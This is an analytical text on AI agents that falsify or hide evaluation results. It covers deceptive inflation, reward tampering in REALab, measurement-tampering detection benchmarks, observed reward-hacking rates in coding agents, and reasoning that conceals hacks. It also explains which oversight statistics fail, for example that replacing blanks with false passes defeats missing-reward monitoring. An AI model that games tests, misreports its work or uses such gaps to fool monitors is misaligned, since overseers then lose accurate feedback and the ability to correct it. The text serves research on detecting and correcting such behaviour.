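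Let $p$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden error when the log is empty, and suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. A failure with a visible error message scores 0, and an empty log scores $1-p$. The agent therefore gains by hiding an error unless the rater is certain that an error was hidden whenever the log is empty.

A higher $p$ makes an agent gain less from hiding, but it also gives the agent a reason to advertise its success, because an agent that succeeds and leaves an empty log loses $p$. Suppose $p=0.3$ and a detailed log takes effort worth 0.1 to the user. Writing the log raises the agent's score by 0.3, which outweighs the 0.1 even if the user didn't need the log. The paper calls this risk overjustification. It calls the risk from hiding, in which the agent makes its work look better than it is, deceptive inflation.

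The raters in the example are fairly careful, since they consider only events that could have produced what they saw, but they can still misjudge how likely those events are. The example also assumes that $p$ is the same for a completely empty log as for one that goes quiet after a successful first step, although people might judge the two differently.

Training can make a rater's initially accurate belief wrong. If 10% of empty logs hide an error at first, a rater who scores each one at 0.9 is accurate on average. If training then rewards hiding errors until 60% of empty logs hide one, the correct average score falls to 0.4, but a rater who hasn't noticed the change still gives 0.9. The outcome is hidden from the rater, but the learning algorithm still receives a score for every attempt, so its data contains wrong rewards rather than missing ones.

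### If the observer knows the policy

A rater who knew how often the agent hid errors could adjust for it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) examine this case in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In their games, a human and an AI assistant share a goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is, and each may see only part of the situation.

They define interference as a loss of information. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise or discarding detail, without knowing the true situation. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. By this definition, a monitor that always reads "pass" and one that is always blank are equally uninformative,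 because neither reading depends on what happened.

Emmons and colleagues show that interference doesn't have to produce false beliefs, because a human who knows the assistant's policy and how the game works can keep calibrated beliefs. This means that events the human considers 75% likely happen 75% of the time. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and reports half of its 40 failures as passes, so the record shows 80 passes and 20 failures. An observer who knows the agent's rule can work out that the true pass rate is 60% and that a recorded pass is genuine with probability 60/80, or 75%, but can't tell which of the 80 passes are genuine. If the agent had left those 20 failures blank instead, the same observer would know that every blank was a failure and would lose no information.

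When the policy changes between rounds, the human also needs to know the starting policy and the rule for updating it. Engineers training a language model have both, as weights and training code, but they can't tell from them how often the next version will hide a failure. A calibrated probability distribution over possible policies is enough in principle.

### Why a helpful assistant might interfere

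The overseer shouldn't treat every case of interference as a sign of bad intent. Emmons and colleagues give three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the human's goal might interfere.

An assistant may hide information to convey something it can't easily say. In one example, a user asks for a list of ten versions of a program, and the assistant removes those that won't work with the user's other software. On its own, this action removes information, but a user who knows that the assistant always filters this way learns which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged over the assistant's whole policy, there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it.

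The assistant may also want to learn what the user prefers. A user who is offered two similar computers may choose by a minor feature, so the choice doesn't reveal a more important preference. The assistant could misdescribe one of the computers so that the choice does reveal it. This is a false report rather than an omission, and it becomes unnecessary if the assistant and user can exchange messages and the user otherwise plays optimally.

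A third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary lists only the better option. In a standard model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when the difference in value looks larger. With the summary, the better option has an expected value of 4, and the user earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and earns 3.86 on average.

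An agent could have a good reason to suppress a test score, such as knowing that the test is broken and will fail correct work. But the overseer would see the same blank if the agent were hiding a real failure. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can freely send messages to the human, some optimal solution needs no interfering actions, so an agent with a good objection to a test can report both the score and the objection. They caution that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

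### From corrupted rewards to REALab

Everitt and colleagues formally modelled falsified rewards in 2017, well before these papers. In their corrupt reward Markov decision process, a corruption function can change the reward before the agent observes it. In *REALab* (2020), Kumar, Uesato and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and advice, and built a simulator for it at DeepMind.

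REALab is a three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. It stores the reward in the positions of two blocks, which the agent can push or carry, whereas ordinary simulators send the reward through a channel the agent can't touch. The reward is the distance between the blocks along one axis. Moving one block corrupts the current reading, while moving the other corrupts later readings too. The researchers measure the true reward separately and use it only for evaluation.

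The paper describes how three kinds of agent behaved in a task with small apples worth 1 and large apples worth 10 behind a locked door.

- The agent trained on rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples.
- The agent trained to imitate demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it scored somewhat lower than the demonstrator.
- The agent trained to choose the action with the best immediate advice mostly collected apples, but it picked up the blocks when it came close enough to affect them with its next action.

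These qualitative observations show that the kind of feedback affects whether an agent tampers, but not how common tampering would be elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues also say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working, a problem that also arises with crashes.

In REALab, the blocks always return a number, wherever the agent puts them, so a reward can be false but never missing. If the system reported a blank whenever someone had moved a block, the same interference would be visible as a missing reward. Tamper-evident seals on electricity meters work on this principle.

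### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

Even when the monitor can't produce a blank, a detector may flag a suspicious reading so that the overseer can set it aside. In coding theory terms, this turns an error into an erasure. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing such detectors.

Each example has several measurements of one outcome. In a small trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger untrusted set, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome was a failure, and the paper calls such a case a fake positive. The detector has to separate fake positives from real ones without seeing true labels for the untrusted set. Roger and colleagues compared each method with simple baselines and, as a ceiling, with a classifier trained on the true labels.

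| Dataset | Measurements | Fake positives in training data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on whether a simulated vault still holds a diamond | 10% of untrusted examples | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of what three inspections of an AI's profits would find | 13% of all examples | Three methods beat the baselines, but none came close to the ceiling |
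| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | 2% of all examples | The best method was well above the baselines but below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Five to ten test cases for each program | 5% of untrusted examples | Simple baselines did better than the new methods |

In the diamond dataset, 40% of untrusted examples are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so when all three measurements report success, they are wrong a fifth of the time. Redundant measurements can't help detect the fakes, because three false readings look exactly like three true ones. The detector needs other evidence, such as the actions that led to the readings.

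The best method on the stories and texts used cases where the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with some measurements but not others. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on a language model's internal activity to recognise these cases, then used it to look for signs of tampering when every measurement agreed. This can work only if successful and unsuccessful tampering leave similar traces.

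The datasets are artificial, because the researchers constructed the mismatches themselves instead of training a model to tamper. The function-correctness data was the closest to ordinary engineering, but the new methods failed on it, partly because the models were poor at predicting the test results.

### Detection in working coding agents

The later benchmark *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave real coding agents 154 hard programming problems and checked for reward hacking, such as solutions that fitted only the visible tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it found clear reward hacking in 0.7% of attempts by OpenAI's Codex, 2.1% by Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.7% by Google's Gemini CLI, all using models from 2025. On the nine problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, the counts were four, three and two, in the same order. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate,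 but the results suggest that agents cheat more when honest work may not pass the tests.

On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 read each solution and caught every confirmed case from Codex and Claude Code, with one false alarm. Extra tests hidden from the agents added little, because some shortcuts passed those too. There were only 12 confirmed cases, and human reviewers mainly read solutions that some method had already flagged, so the true miss rate could be higher.

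An agent's written reasoning may be less reliable evidence. When Hu and colleagues trained four models to write code, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of confirmed reward hacks in two of them and nearly all in the other two. The researchers could identify the hacks because they used a second, stricter evaluator for audits but not for training. In one set of runs, the pass rate under the training evaluator rose while the rate under the stricter one stayed near zero.

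When a detector flags a reading as false, dropping the episode from training would be a mistake, because that is equivalent to giving it the average recorded reward. Suppose that average is 0.75, and the detector catches 90% of falsified passes and never flags an honest attempt. If caught episodes are dropped, a falsified attempt receives $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.75=0.775$ on average, so training favours tampering on any attempt with less than a 77.5% chance of passing honestly. If caught episodes score zero instead, a falsified attempt receives 0.1 on average, and training favours tampering only when the chance of passing honestly is below 10%.

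### Which missing-data tools still work

Random audits also work on falsified scores, but the overseer needs many more of them because they have to include episodes that already have a score. In the falsified record above, the overseer would audit some of the 800 recorded passes, of which 160 are false. If 50 audits find 10 false passes, the estimated pass rate is $0.8\times0.8=64\%$, with a standard error of 4.6 points. When the agent left its doubtful episodes blank, 50 audits gave a standard error of 1.8 points, because the overseer could concentrate them on the 200 blanks. Reaching the same precision with the falsified record would take about 460 audits. These figures assume that the agent never reports a pass as a failure.

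The audit-based training reward also works for falsified scores if the recorded score replaces the prediction $q$ and every scored episode can be audited. With an audit rate of one in four, a falsified pass earns 1 if it isn't audited and $1+(0-1)/0.25=-3$ if it is, so its average reward is 0, which is its true reward.

Worst-case bounds also work for falsified scores, but an overseer has to guess a limit on how many are false, because they can't be counted in a log the way blanks can. If up to 200 of the 1,000 scores might be wrong in either direction, 800 recorded passes mean a true pass rate anywhere from 60% to 100%. That range is twice as wide as the one for 200 blanks, which matches the rule in coding theory that correcting one error takes as much redundancy as correcting two erasures.

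Tipping-point analysis works too, with a different parameter. Let $f$ be the share of failures that the monitor reports as passes, and let $r$ be the recorded pass rate. Then

$$r=p+(1-p)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{r-f}{1-f}.$$

With $r=0.8$, the new policy loses its lead over the old one if more than a third of its failures appear as passes. In the example, 160 of its 360 failures do.

To correct a falsified record using substitute signals, such as bug reports, the overseer needs reliable report rates from another source. In the earlier method, the overseer learned from scored episodes that reports follow 10% of passes and 60% of failures. In the falsified record, reports follow 20% of recorded passes, because some of those passes are really failures. If the overseer knows the correct rates from an older policy with reliable scores, the share $x$ of recorded passes that are false satisfies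 $0.1(1-x)+0.6x=0.2$, which gives $x=0.2$ and recovers the 160 false passes. Without those rates, the overseer would conclude that a fifth of successful programs attract bug reports.

Inverse-probability weighting and Heckman's selection model can't correct for falsified outcomes. Both use the pattern of missing rewards to adjust the average, and a complete record has no missing rewards, so they return the recorded 80%. Monitoring for a rise in the share of missing rewards also fails, and can mislead. If an agent switches from hiding its failures to reporting them as passes, that share falls to zero and the recorded pass rate goes up.
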